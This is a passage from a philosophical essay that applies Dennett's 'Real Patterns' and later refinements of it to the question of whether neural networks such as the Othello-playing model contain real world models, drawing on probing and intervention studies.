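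Since the machine can run any program, it can run one that plays chess against itself. Dennett asks how one would predict what the cells will do next. One could apply Conway's rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who guesses that the cells form a computer can reason about symbols and machine states instead, which is much quicker. An observer who also guesses that the computer is playing chess can work out White's best move and translate it back into a stream of gliders. The observer can make this prediction in their head, but it may fail because the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine during a game.

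Dennett thinks we can save the same effort when we predict people. If you throw a brick at someone, he will duck. We can predict this at once from the intentional stance, but nobody could predict it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles. In Dennett's view, anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has also found a causal power.

Dennett's argument changes when he moves from the frames to the chess computer, though he doesn't dwell on the change. In the frames, a good description saves bits. The history of a Life grid already has an exact description that takes very few bits, namely its starting state and Conway's rule, and talking about chess does little to shorten it. Treating the grid as a chess player saves computation instead. A description can save a lot of one and little of the other, and some later repairs to the account depend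 on this difference.

### Five positions on the reality of beliefs

Dennett uses the frames and the galaxy to compare his view with those of four other philosophers. All five agree that folk psychology, the philosophers' term for talk of belief and desire, is a popular way of predicting what people will do. On Dennett's reading, only Rorty refuses to treat its success as an objective fact about the world.

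Jerry Fodor holds the most strongly realist view, which Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism". Fodor thinks beliefs are things in the head, just as blood cells and viruses are things in the body. On his view, the pattern in someone's behaviour is good evidence of a belief only if a cleaner version of that pattern exists in the brain. Donald Davidson is a regular-strength realist who finds the pattern in what people do and say. He allows that two interpreters may describe it differently, but compares their descriptions to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

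Dennett's mild realism differs from Davidson's over the case of Jones and Brown. Two interpretations of a person can lead to different bets about what the person will do, unlike two thermometers with different scales, which never lead to different bets about the weather. Dennett holds that both interpretations may still describe real patterns, and that no deeper fact makes one of them the true account of what the person believes.

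Richard Rorty holds that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett asks how folk psychology would then differ from astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. He answers that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, "but only by selling the patterns to others". He adds that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a current nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart represents the coast accurately.

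Paul Churchland, the eliminativist, is at the far end. He admires folk psychology's predictive record as much as anyone, but expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will drop the old one, an expectation Dennett calls a hunch.

Dennett says that Fodor and Churchland both go further than the evidence requires, but he doesn't claim to have refuted either. He finds his own view clearer than the labels "realism" and "instrumentalism", and he leaves the question of which one applies to anyone who still finds them helpful.

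Engel thinks this avoids the issue. Dennett had written that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, and also that one can discern it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy. Engel reads the first statement as realism and the second as a view that ties truth to verification. The compression test eases some of the tension, since a description can be shorter than the bit map before anyone has thought of it. It doesn't answer Engel's other complaint, that Dennett never says exactly how the pattern an interpreter sees relates to the person's physical states. The bar code pattern can be in the frame whatever process printed it, but a realist about representation usually wants to know about that process.

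### Repairs to the criterion

John Haugeland, in his essay "Pattern and Being" (1993), found two ideas of pattern in Dennett's paper. In the first, a pattern is an orderly arrangement of elements, and compression measures the order. In the second, a pattern is by definition something one could recognise. Frame F has a pattern in the first sense but not the second, because its generator supplies order that no viewer will ever recognise. The second idea also needs a standard of correctness, since otherwise anything that strikes the observer as a pattern would count as one, and recognising a pattern would mean no more than seeming to see one.

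Haugeland's solution is that whether recognition is correct has to depend on the thing recognised, but the larger pattern sets the standards for correctness. In bad handwriting, for example, the same squiggle may be an "n" in one word and a "u" in the next, and the word determines which reading is correct. This complication doesn't arise in the dot frames because each dot is already black or white before anyone looks for bars. Where the elements themselves depend on the pattern, there may be no neutral bit map to compare a description's length with. Haugeland's solution thus explains how an observer can be wrong about a pattern, but it loses the clean count of bits that made Dennett's test look objective.

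James Ladyman and Don Ross tightened Dennett's test because they wanted to use real patterns as a theory of what exists in all the sciences, and the test is too permissive for that. It counts an enormous number of patterns as real, and it seems to make their reality depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) quotes the two-part definition from their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. First, the pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases nobody has observed yet. Second, it must carry information about some pattern *P* more efficiently than the bit map of *P* does, and no physically possible device could predict *P* from another real pattern that is more efficient still.

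They measure efficiency by logical depth, roughly the amount of computation needed to unpack data from a very short description. This suits the Game of Life better than counting bits does, because treating the configuration as a chess player takes less computation than applying Conway's rule. The clause about other patterns excludes redundant ones. A pattern does not count as real if a simpler one already gives every prediction it does.

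Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up*, a chapter written for the same collection as McAllister's, sums up the idea in the slogan that to be is to be a real pattern. He adds that the Game of Life is a misleading model of nature in several respects. It has a bottom level that fixes everything else, while physics may have none. Its gliders also appear in only one kind of data, whereas scientists usually believe in an object once they have detected it in several independent ways. They did so with atoms when very different experiments agreed on how many there are in a given amount of a substance. That practice suggests a stricter test than compression of one data set, although Ladyman presents it as a lesson from the history of science and not as an addition to the definition of a real pattern.

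McAllister thinks that no such repair can work. One can write any data set as the sum of any pattern and a remainder, and scientists routinely find several patterns in the same measurements. Oceanographers measuring the height of the sea find a bulge around the equator, which they attribute to the earth's rotation. They also find broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, and small local differences caused by tides, winds and currents. Someone studying the bulge treats the effects of tides as noise, but other oceanographers study those effects. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

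Against Ladyman and Ross in particular, he objects that their reference to physically possible devices assumes the physics that the theory of patterns should help to justify. He also reads the redundancy clause as allowing only one real pattern per data set, which the oceans seem to contradict because they have both tides and an equatorial bulge. That reading looks too strict. The clause excludes a less efficient pattern only when a more efficient one makes the same predictions, and nobody can predict tides from the equatorial bulge.

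His main argument is that compression is a poor guide to causes. Suppose a cause leaves a pattern in the results of an experiment. By changing the other influences on the experiment, one can bury that pattern in so much noise that a different pattern, with no single cause behind it, compresses the new results better. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer the structure of the world from a single data set. It is less of a problem for Dennett's original claim, which was only that a pattern exists *in* some data, not that it would exist in other data too. The argument also does not show that all patterns are equal, because an arbitrary pattern usually takes as many bits to state as it saves and so fails Dennett's test.

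In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse (2022) worries that Dennett's account leaves its commitment to realism unclear. He asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern, the system really has it. If the program has to be long and contrived, most of the pattern probably comes from the translation. His criterion is therefore the complexity of what the interpreter adds, rather than how much the pattern compresses the data.

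The last repair deals with a practical obstacle. Chaitin's definition refers to the shortest program that will produce the data, and no general procedure can find the length of that program. This doesn't trouble Dennett's claim that patterns exist unnoticed, but it means that no brain could find patterns by computing the quantity that defines them. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, replaces it with total description length:

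total length = *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*)

Here *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to state a model *M*, and *L*(*D*|*M*) is the number needed to state the data *D* given the model. Their sum is the combined length of the rule and the exceptions in the dot frames example. One can calculate this sum, or at least approximate it, for a chosen family of models and a chosen way of coding them. Under the principle of minimum description length, one should prefer the model with the smallest sum.

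Gładziejewski's example is the string 0110111001101110. The rule "repeat 01" takes 2 bits and gets ten digits wrong. The rule "repeat 01101111" takes 8 bits and gets two wrong. At one bit per mistake, the totals are 12 and 10 bits, compared with 16 for the bare listing, so the longer rule compresses the string more. The example doesn't count the bits needed to specify where the mistakes are. If these were counted with the entropy formula, neither rule's total would be shorter than the listing. The example also omits the best rule, "repeat 01101110", which takes 8 bits and makes no mistakes.

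Dennett then connects this account to theories of the brain. Engineers first used predictive coding to compress signals: the sender and the receiver share a prediction, and the sender transmits only the errors. Many neuroscientists think that perception works in a similar way, and that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. The same calculation can be described in terms of probability. Bayes' rule makes the probability of a model, given the data, proportional to *P*(*M*) × *P*(*D*|*M*). Taking −log₂ of both factors turns the product into a sum of two lengths in bits, so the most probable model is also the one with the shortest total description. A brain that worked like this would find real patterns in its input as it learned, and the everyday world of tables, animals and people would be the set of patterns it had settled on.

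This repair fills a gap in Dennett's paper, which doesn't explain how people came to describe the world in terms of objects and beliefs. It leaves less room than Dennett does for both Jones's and Brown's descriptions, because one description would normally have the smallest total and so count as the better one. Gładziejewski avoids that conflict by setting aside the question of which patterns are best. He also assumes that the brain really builds internal models. In a footnote he concedes that much of his argument might hold in a weaker form for someone who treats the mathematics as a useful tool, or who thinks that organisms are attuned to patterns without representing them.

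## Applying the account to a trained network

All of Dennett's examples are patterns in something an observer can watch, such as dots on a page, cells on a grid or a person ducking. The Othello experiments tested for a pattern in the network's activations, which nobody can see by watching it play. So before we can tell whether the board is a real pattern, we have to specify whether we mean a pattern in the game records, the network's outputs or its activations. A description in terms of the board could compress one of these without compressing the others.

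### Game records, outputs and activations

A full game of Othello has 60 moves. Picking one of 60 squares takes log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, so the bit map of a game is about 354 bits long. Anyone who notices that players never use the same square twice can cut this to log₂(60!), or 272 bits, without knowing the colour of a single disc. Someone who also tracks the colours can rule out illegal moves. Black has only four legal opening moves, for example, so the first move takes 2 bits instead of 5.9. Over millions of games, these savings easily exceed the bits needed to state the rules. The board is therefore a real pattern in the game records, whether or not anyone trains a network on them.

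The network's success at predicting moves is weaker evidence that it uses a board than one might expect. If the logarithm is to base 2, the training penalty −log *p* is the number of bits that a code based on the network's probabilities would need for the next token. Any predictive model can therefore serve as a compressor, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss in *Why We Care About Understanding*. A network that predicts Othello moves well can compress the game records well, but it may do so without using a board. Queloz and Beckmann compare Johannes Kepler, who learned about the planets by reducing Tycho Brahe's observations to three laws, with a stenographer who shortens the same observations by copying them in shorthand, without learning anything about the planets.

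For every list of moves it receives, the network outputs 60 probabilities. The board gives a short, approximate description of these outputs, because we can work out the position, find the legal moves, and expect the network to favour them. For the network trained on synthetic games, the top move is almost always legal. So the board is also a real pattern in the outputs, of the kind the intentional stance picks out. Any other device with the same outputs would show the same pattern, however it worked inside.

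The bit map of the activations consists of 512 numbers per layer for every move. At 16 bits per number, one activation takes 8,192 bits, while a board of 64 squares, each in one of three states, takes at most 64 × log₂ 3, or about 101 bits. If the board determined the whole activation, those 101 bits could replace the 8,192, but if it determined only whether certain weighted sums were high or low, using it would shorten the description by almost nothing. A probe could be equally accurate in both cases, because its accuracy depends on how well one can recover the board from the activation, whereas Dennett's test depends on how well one can recover the activation from the board.

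The high probe scores for Othello therefore don't show on their own that the board state gives a compressed description of the activations. They meet a different standard, which some of the same researchers have since tried to define precisely.

### A definition of a world model

Kenneth Li, first author of the 2022 Othello study, had seen heated arguments about world models in which it wasn't clear what people were arguing about. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that researchers can test.

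The world *W* is whatever produced the data, and an observation function α turns its states into inputs *X*. The network turns inputs into outputs *Y*. It can be split at some layer into *f*₁, which maps the input to that layer's activations *Z*, and *f*₂, which maps *Z* to the output. The model *M* is a simplified version of the world. The function φ₁ maps *W* directly to *M*, and *g* maps *Z* to *M*. In the Othello case, *X* is the list of moves, *M* is the contents of the squares and *g* is the probe.

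The activations contain the world model *M* if both routes from the world lead to the same place:

φ₁(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) for every state *w* of the world

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner that sees a living room through a camera. One can mark the robot's position on a floor plan by looking at the room, or read the position off the robot's activations. If the two positions always agree, the activations contain the floor plan.

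So far the definition is too easy to satisfy. One could pick any *g* and define φ₁ as whatever *g* outputs. If *g* is very complicated, its success shows only that the input contained the information and that *f*₁ preserved it. Both maps must therefore belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For *g*, the class might be linear functions, single neurons or small neural networks. For φ₁, it might be the functions a person can understand, a class that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg admit is vague.

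Whether a network contains a model can depend on the class of functions allowed for *g*. If *g* has to be linear, the Othello network contains a model of "mine" and "yours" but not of black and white, though it contains both if *g* may be a small neural network.

Three further conditions rule out trivial or idle models. A world model is learned if no function from the same simple class yields it directly from the input. Without this condition, we would credit a network with structure that was already in its data. Tables of how often words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, for instance, so it takes more work to show that the maps in Llama-2 are learned. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that if the state of a changing system has *n* dimensions, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct it, up to a smooth distortion.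 A network trained on those readings might therefore seem to have learned a model of the hidden system when it has only passed on its input.

A world model is emergent if no simple function can compute it from the network's output. A network trained to rate the mood of a text will contain information about mood because the task requires it, so that information is not emergent.

The causal condition is about whether the rest of the network uses the model. The activations might have two parts, one of which contains the model while *f*₂ reads only the other. A model is causally complete if it determines the whole output, so that some function φ₂ satisfies φ₂(*g*(*z*)) = *f*₂(*z*). Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't expect to find a complete model in a system like ChatGPT, so they also define a weaker version, in which the model determines some aspect of the output that varies:

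*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*))

Here *h* picks out the aspect. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote favourable text when the researchers held this neuron at one, and unfavourable text when they held it at zero. The neuron determines the tone of the text without determining the next character.

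Real networks rarely satisfy any of these equations exactly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation, and what counts as good depends on the context. They also allow for local world models, which hold only for some states of the world, and suspect that any world model in a general-purpose system is local. If a network meets the definition only approximately, its world model explains only part of what it does. Their example is the Othello network, which contains a model of the board but also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

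### A lamp with one button

The smallest useful example is a lamp with a single button. The lamp starts off, and each press toggles it. A network receives a record with a 1 for each second in which someone pressed the button and a 0 for each second in which no one did. The model *M* is one bit, which is 1 when the lamp is on.

A two-second record is enough to show that no linear function of the record yields this bit. The records 00, 10, 01 and 11 leave the lamp off, on, on and off. Suppose *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ + *c* gives the right answer for each. The record 00 requires *c* = 0, and the records 10 and 01 then require *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. But 11 then gives 2 instead of 0.

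Using a cut-off *t* and counting the lamp as on whenever the sum is above it doesn't help. For the records 10 and 01, *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* must be above *t*, so *a* + *b* + 2*c* must be more than 2*t*. For 00 and 11, *c* and *a* + *b* + *c* must be no more than *t*, so *a* + *b* + 2*c* must also be no more than 2*t*, which is a contradiction. If a linear probe can read the lamp from the activations, the network has computed something that a linear probe could not read from the input, so the model is learned.

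If the network's task is to report whether the lamp is on, the model isn't emergent, because the output is the model. Suppose instead that a caretaker visits the room and, if the lamp is on, moves the window blind to its other position, up or down. The network is told where the blind starts and has to output its position before and after the visit. The lamp was on if the two positions differ. By the same argument as before, no linear function of the two positions gives the lamp's state, so a lamp bit in the activations would now be emergent.

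To test whether the bit is causal, we change the activations so that the probe reads "on" instead of "off" and check whether the network now moves the blind. The weaker causal condition requires only that the bit determine whether the blind moves, which it can do even though it carries no information about where the blind started and so can't determine the whole output.

Most of the definition has a counterpart in Dennett's account.

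| In the definition | In the lamp network | In Dennett's account |
|---|---|---|
| Activations *Z* | All the numbers at one layer, for every record | Bit map |
| Model *M*, read by *g* | One bit and the direction that carries it | Pattern |
| Simple *g* and φ₁ | A single weighted sum | Short rule |
| Cases where the two routes disagree | Records after which the probe gets the lamp wrong | Noise |
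| Whatever *g* discards | The blind's position and everything else in *Z* | Noise |

The last two rows show the difference between compressing the lamp's states and compressing the activations. Suppose the lamp is on after half of 1,000 records and the probe gets 1% of them wrong. Listing the lamp's states takes 1,000 bits, but correcting the probe's readings takes only about 81. This large saving applies only to the lamp's states. To compress the activations in Dennett's sense, one would also have to count the bits needed to describe everything that *g* discards, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do not count. A world model by their definition could therefore be a very small part of what is in the activations.

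*Real Patterns* has no direct counterpart to the "learned" condition, because a bar code is in a frame whether or not it was already in the picture the frame was copied from. The closest equivalent is Ladyman and Ross's clause against redundant patterns. Dennett doesn't require a separate test of causation either, since he already counts a predictive pattern in behaviour as a causal power. That is harder to accept for activations, because a probe may detect something that the rest of the network doesn't use.

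### A perfect player without a model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave accuracy out of their definition. They point out that a program could easily predict every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than a million possible sequences of moves, including unfinished games, so the table would fit on a phone. If its rows are in arbitrary order, no simple *g* relates the number of the row the program looks up to the position on the board.

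But the result depends on how the program stores the row. If it has a separate switch for every row and turns on one at a time, a linear function could give each switch its own weights and return the board, or any other output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a control for such cases that replaces *f*₁ with a random function, much like the untrained networks in the probing studies. An equally simple probe would still work on the switches under this control, because it doesn't matter which switch goes with which row. A probe fitted to only some of the switches would also be useless for the others.

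Suppose the table's entries are good replies instead of positions. From the intentional stance, the table then looks like a competent player. An opponent who expects it to take every win and block every threat will predict its moves well, and "it plays perfect tic-tac-toe" is far shorter than a list of the entries. So by Dennett's test there is a real pattern in the table's outputs, although by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition there is no world model inside it. Both can be right, because outputs and internals are different data. Showing that a network plays as if it represents the board therefore doesn't settle whether it does.

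Othello has far too many games for anyone to build such a table. A network that almost never makes an illegal move must be computing something, but its record of legal moves doesn't show what it is computing.

### Training as a search for real patterns

Few researchers have applied Dennett's account to neural networks, and those who have don't all apply it to the same data. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, apply it to the training data. An architecture allows a huge family of functions, one for each setting of the weights, and training selects one of them. Pizzochero and Ratti regard the selected function as a compact set of rules, more efficient than a list of every input with its label, so on their view training is a search for real patterns.

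They use this idea to ask whether a network's correct answers are predictions in the philosophers' sense, or whether the network merely accommodates data it was built to fit. They trained a small image-recognition network to detect breast cancer metastases in pictures of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on 34,904 pictures from another hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. Given a random metastatic picture and a random non-metastatic one, the network rated the metastatic picture as more likely to show metastasis 98% of the time on new slides from the first hospital and 94% of the time on slides from the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

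Pizzochero and Ratti infer that the network had found some patterns peculiar to the first hospital and others that both hospitals share, presumably those that mark metastases. They consider a correct answer about a new picture from the first hospital pure accommodation, because the picture has the same patterns as the training data. Such an answer is also weak evidence that the network has learned about metastases, since a network that relied on the first hospital's staining would have done just as well. A correct answer about a picture from the second hospital is better evidence, though still mostly accommodation.

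To show how much is accommodation, they measured how far each picture's activation lies from those of the most similar training pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten neighbours, the median distance was 0.11 for pictures the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. They also tested ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million weights, on proteins that entered a database five years after the model's training data ended. The distances for its correct answers were similarly short, with a median of 0.17.

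The same reasoning applies to the Othello network trained without any games that open on C5. Its success on games that do open on C5 is better evidence than success on more games like those in its training data, although both kinds of game follow the same rules of capture.

Pizzochero and Ratti don't count any bits, and a count might not support them. Their hospital network, a ResNet18 with about 11 million weights, was trained on at most 32,000 pictures, half of them metastatic, so the labels take at most 32,000 bits to list. Written out in full, the network is much longer than that list, and it can't be used to reconstruct the pictures. A trained network can be encoded more briefly, so they may still be right, but a network can generalise well without being an obviously shorter description of its training data.

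They also say in a footnote that their argument doesn't presuppose realism. The patterns they mean are regularities across sets of data, and one can accept those without holding that the network represents metastases.

### Grammar in the language or in the head

Linguists face a similar problem, because grammars are much tidier than the brains and networks that produce grammatical sentences. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that linguistic structure is a real pattern whether it is innate or learned by general statistical methods. They think grammar remains the best short description of what people and models do with language, so the success of language models doesn't make it obsolete.

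Much of Futrell and Mahowald's evidence comes from model outputs, where isolating the pattern takes some work. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, but the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵, because its words are rarer. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in only one respect. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2 gives the right verb the higher probability in all but a few such cases, while people produce the right one about 85% of the time. Futrell and Mahowald treat a speaker's underlying competence in the same way, as a construct justified by how well it explains performance.

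In *The language of real patterns*, one of the commentaries published with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Nefdt and Ladyman relate real patterns to the modal structure of models, which roughly means what a model allows as possible and what it rules out. For Othello, that would include which moves are legal. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, they argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of human language insofar as they capture its modal structure.

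They also question whether Futrell and Mahowald's real patterns are in the language or in the head, and whether the account is backwards. In the Game of Life a simple rule produces complicated patterns, but in language a neat theory is supposed to sit on top of a messy mechanism. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald's reply, argues that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life's gliders. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably no single thing in the head that corresponds to each belief, but talk of belief still explains what people do. Futrell and Mahowald write that a pattern can be real "even when it does not map neatly onto any single mechanism".

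It helps to distinguish the data in which each pattern is found. A pattern in the language is like the board in the game records, and a pattern in the head is like the board in the network's activations. Futrell and Mahowald mostly defend a theory of observable linguistic behaviour, which falls between these two and is like the board in the network's outputs. Their answer is consistent with Dennett's, but a lookup table for tic-tac-toe would pass the same behavioural test.

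In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Raphaël Millière argues that they claim too little. Many stable statistical regularities are real patterns in Dennett's sense, but a grammar is traditionally a hypothesis about an algorithm that builds and transforms structured representations step by step. He thinks researchers can find out whether a language model carries out a given algorithm, and describes a test for this.

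The experimenter first writes the algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another. In subject-verb agreement, for example, the subject's number, singular or plural, determines the form of the verb. The experimenter then looks for a part of the activations that might carry the subject's number, runs the model on one sentence with a singular subject and another with a plural subject, and copies that part from the second run into the first. If it does carry the subject's number, the model should switch to the plural verb across many such pairs of sentences. The experiment on line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku worked in much the same way.

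Millière also considers the objection that, with a contrived enough mapping, any network carries out any algorithm. He would allow only fairly simple mappings and require the algorithm to predict what the model does on unfamiliar inputs and under new interventions. These requirements are close to the ones Li, Viégas and Wattenberg place on *g* and φ₂. For Millière, an algorithm that meets them is still a real pattern, but of a special class, because it has to remain accurate when someone interferes with the mechanism.

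Futrell and Mahowald welcome such experiments but expect less tidy results. A method with too much freedom can find structure that isn't there, and they doubt that either a brain or a large network contains a circuit that computes a grammatical function exactly. On Dennett's account, a pattern can be real even if the match is inexact, since a bar code with a quarter of its dots wrong is still a bar code. Because matches may be inexact, researchers who claim to have found an algorithm need to report how often their interventions fail as well as succeed.

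## The realist reading: board states as inner causes

A realist about the Othello network thinks it has an inner record of the board that helps produce its moves. Good play is weak evidence for this, because a big enough lookup table would play just as well. The realist has a better argument based on what researchers found inside the network.

1. The activations carry information about the board, since a simple probe can read almost every square from them.
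2. When researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different board, the network's moves change as they would if the board itself had changed.
3. This holds even for boards that no legal game can reach, which therefore never came up in training.
4. The best explanation is that the network has inner states that correspond to the squares, and that these states help to determine its moves.
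5. So "the network represents E6 as mine" names an inner state that does some of the work, and would do so if nobody had ever fitted a probe.

Experiments directly support points 1 to 3. To reach point 4, the realist has to rule out other explanations of the same results. For point 5, the realist also has to assume that such a state represents the board and doesn't merely affect the moves.

### From information to use

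Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider whether the activations contain only the list of moves and the probe learned the rules of Othello during its own training. If so, the probe would be computing the board from the moves and the network would have no record of it, which would defeat the argument. They reply that the interventions rule this out, because editing the activations the probe reads changed the network's moves in the expected way.

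The boards that no legal game can reach strengthen the realists' reply, because an edit that produces such a board can't be working just by making the activation resemble an activation from a different legal game.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an inner state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances; and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These conditions are an attempt to meet William Ramsey's "job description challenge", which is to explain what makes a posited representation more than just another cause.

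Yetman measures information as mutual information:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the average uncertainty about *X*, in bits, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty left after learning *Y*. If a square is empty 47% of the time and otherwise equally often black or white, which is roughly the average over a full game of Othello, the uncertainty about it is 1.53 bits. If a probe identifies the square's contents from the activation with 1.7% errors, at most about 0.14 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activation carries at least 1.38 bits about the square.

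Carrying information is common, though, and the other conditions narrow what counts as representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink in stock at the printing works. Someone who finds their way with the map exploits only the information about streets, so on Yetman's account it represents the streets and not the ink. Using the map to soak up spilled milk would exploit neither kind of information.

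In Yetman's view, the Othello network meets all four conditions. He takes the success of a small probe as evidence that later layers could read the same information, and the interventions as evidence that they do. He also warns that an intervention with no effect proves little. If lightning and a grease fire both set a house alight at once, preventing one won't save it. The Othello network has this kind of redundancy. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc in the board state encoded at a single layer, the next layer tended to restore it, so anyone who tested only one layer might have concluded that the board state had no effect.

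An edit can also change more than the property it targets, because the same internal state can represent several properties. Yetman endorses a control proposed by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which checks whether probes for other properties still give the same answers after the edit. Karvonen's chess edits would not fully pass this control, since deleting a piece also blurred the probe's reading of nearby pawns.

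### Fodor's inner pattern

Jerry Fodor is the strongest realist of the five philosophers in *Real Patterns*. As Dennett describes his view, an inner state with effects is not enough, because the pattern that people dimly see in behaviour must also exist inside the head, where a suitable instrument would find it more clearly and with less noise. On this view, behaviour looks noisy because performance errors and other disturbances obscure a clean inner process. The program that drew the bar-code frames likewise started with perfect bars and added noise.

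If the Othello network fits Fodor's picture, its activations should represent the board with less noise than its moves do. The table compares the error rates from Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, and Karvonen.

| Network and probe | Squares the probe gets wrong | Average wrong squares per board | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, synthetic games, nonlinear probe | 1.7% | 1.1 | 0.01% |
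| Same network, linear probe for "mine" and "yours" | 0.4% | 0.3 | 0.01% |
| Othello, championship games, nonlinear probe | 9.4% | 6.0 | 5.17% |
| Chess, larger network, linear probe | 0.4% | 0.3 | 0.2% |

At first, this seems to be the opposite of what Fodor would expect, because the moves contain fewer errors than the inner board in every row. The nonlinear probe gets about one square wrong per board on average in the synthetic games, while the network's top move is illegal only once in 10,000 predictions.

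The two rates measure different things, however. The probe has to classify all 64 squares, but the network has to find only one legal move, and whether a move is legal depends on a few lines of squares. With ten legal moves available, the network could have several discs wrong and still choose a legal move. It would do worse on a test that required ranking every legal move above every illegal one.

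Some of the errors may also come from the probe rather than the network. Relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours" removed most of the linear probe's errors without any change to the network. The network's internal board may therefore be more accurate than even the best probe so far has shown.

A fair version of Fodor's test would compare the inner board and the move in the same position. If the network makes an illegal move while its inner board is correct, the noise entered later, as Fodor would expect. If the inner board is wrong and the move would be legal on it, the error was already in the board. The network may also move correctly when the probe decodes the wrong owner for a disc that matters. Then either the probe has decoded the activation incorrectly or the network is relying on something else. Average error rates can't distinguish these possibilities.

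A probe also differs from the instrument Fodor needs, which Dennett calls a "syntactoscope". A syntactoscope would identify the formal features of sentences in the brain without using their meaning. Researchers train a probe on labels taken from the real board, so they start with the meaning and search for a form that corresponds to it.

Dennett explains how clean patterns can arise without a clean inner process. He drew a second set of frames by scattering black dots around five centres, so that each bar faded gradually into white. A program then repeatedly chose a vertical strip of three dots at random and gave all three the majority colour. Where 80% of the dots are black, three independent dots have a black majority about 90% of the time. Where 90% are black, the figure rises to about 97%. Repeated votes therefore produce sharp edges, though nothing in the process specified where they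 should be. Dennett thinks language has a similar effect on belief, because people have to express a complicated brain state in separate words, which makes the state look more definite than it is.

Both measures in the table involve a step like this. The Othello network outputs 60 probabilities, but the illegal-move rate counts only the highest. The probe outputs three scores for each square, and again only the highest counts. So a blurred inner state could yield both a definite board and a definite move.

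So the experiments partly meet Fodor's standard. They show a pattern inside the network, with separate directions for separate squares, but they don't show that this pattern is cleaner than the one in the moves. They also test whether the network represents the discs, not whether it represents the rules. Dennett points out that a well-designed system can follow a rule without representing it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics. The Othello network could represent the discs and still follow the rules of capture without representing them.

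### Causal power without an inner vehicle

Some readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* thought Dennett was saying that beliefs don't cause anything. He answered in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right kind "has ipso facto discovered a causal power". A causal power, in this sense, is a difference in the world that makes a later difference, and one can test for it by changing one variable and watching another. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It is likely to draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. What the sign means to its readers predicts the size of the crowd much better than the colour of the lettering does. On Dennett's view, this is enough to show that the belief has a causal power without looking inside the customers' heads.

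The Othello interventions are also tests of this kind. Researchers switch an activation between "mine" and "yours", and the network's moves change with it. Fodor's realist would expect this result if the network has an inner board. Dennett would expect it too if the board is a predictive pattern in the activations, and would say that the researchers had found the pattern's causal power. A successful intervention therefore doesn't favour either view.

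If the network had still played legally but no edit had changed its moves, the realist would have had to give up the inner board or look for it elsewhere. Dennett could still have said that the network plays as if it keeps track of the discs, because that pattern is in its outputs. He allows that there may be an inner pattern of the kind Fodor requires, but thinks that Fodor's view goes beyond the evidence. The Othello experiments supply some of that evidence for one small network, but they don't show that an inner pattern is necessary.

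The realist can answer that the experiments found more than Dennett's footnote requires. In the restaurant example, only the sign and the customers differ, which leaves open what happens inside anyone's head. In the Othello experiments, researchers kept the list of moves the same and changed particular directions in particular layers, so they had found a localised vehicle. *Mental Representation* (Martínez 2025) describes mental representations as entities that cognitive scientists posit somewhere within a system and that stand for something else. The direction for E6 fits that description better than a pattern spread across someone's behaviour.

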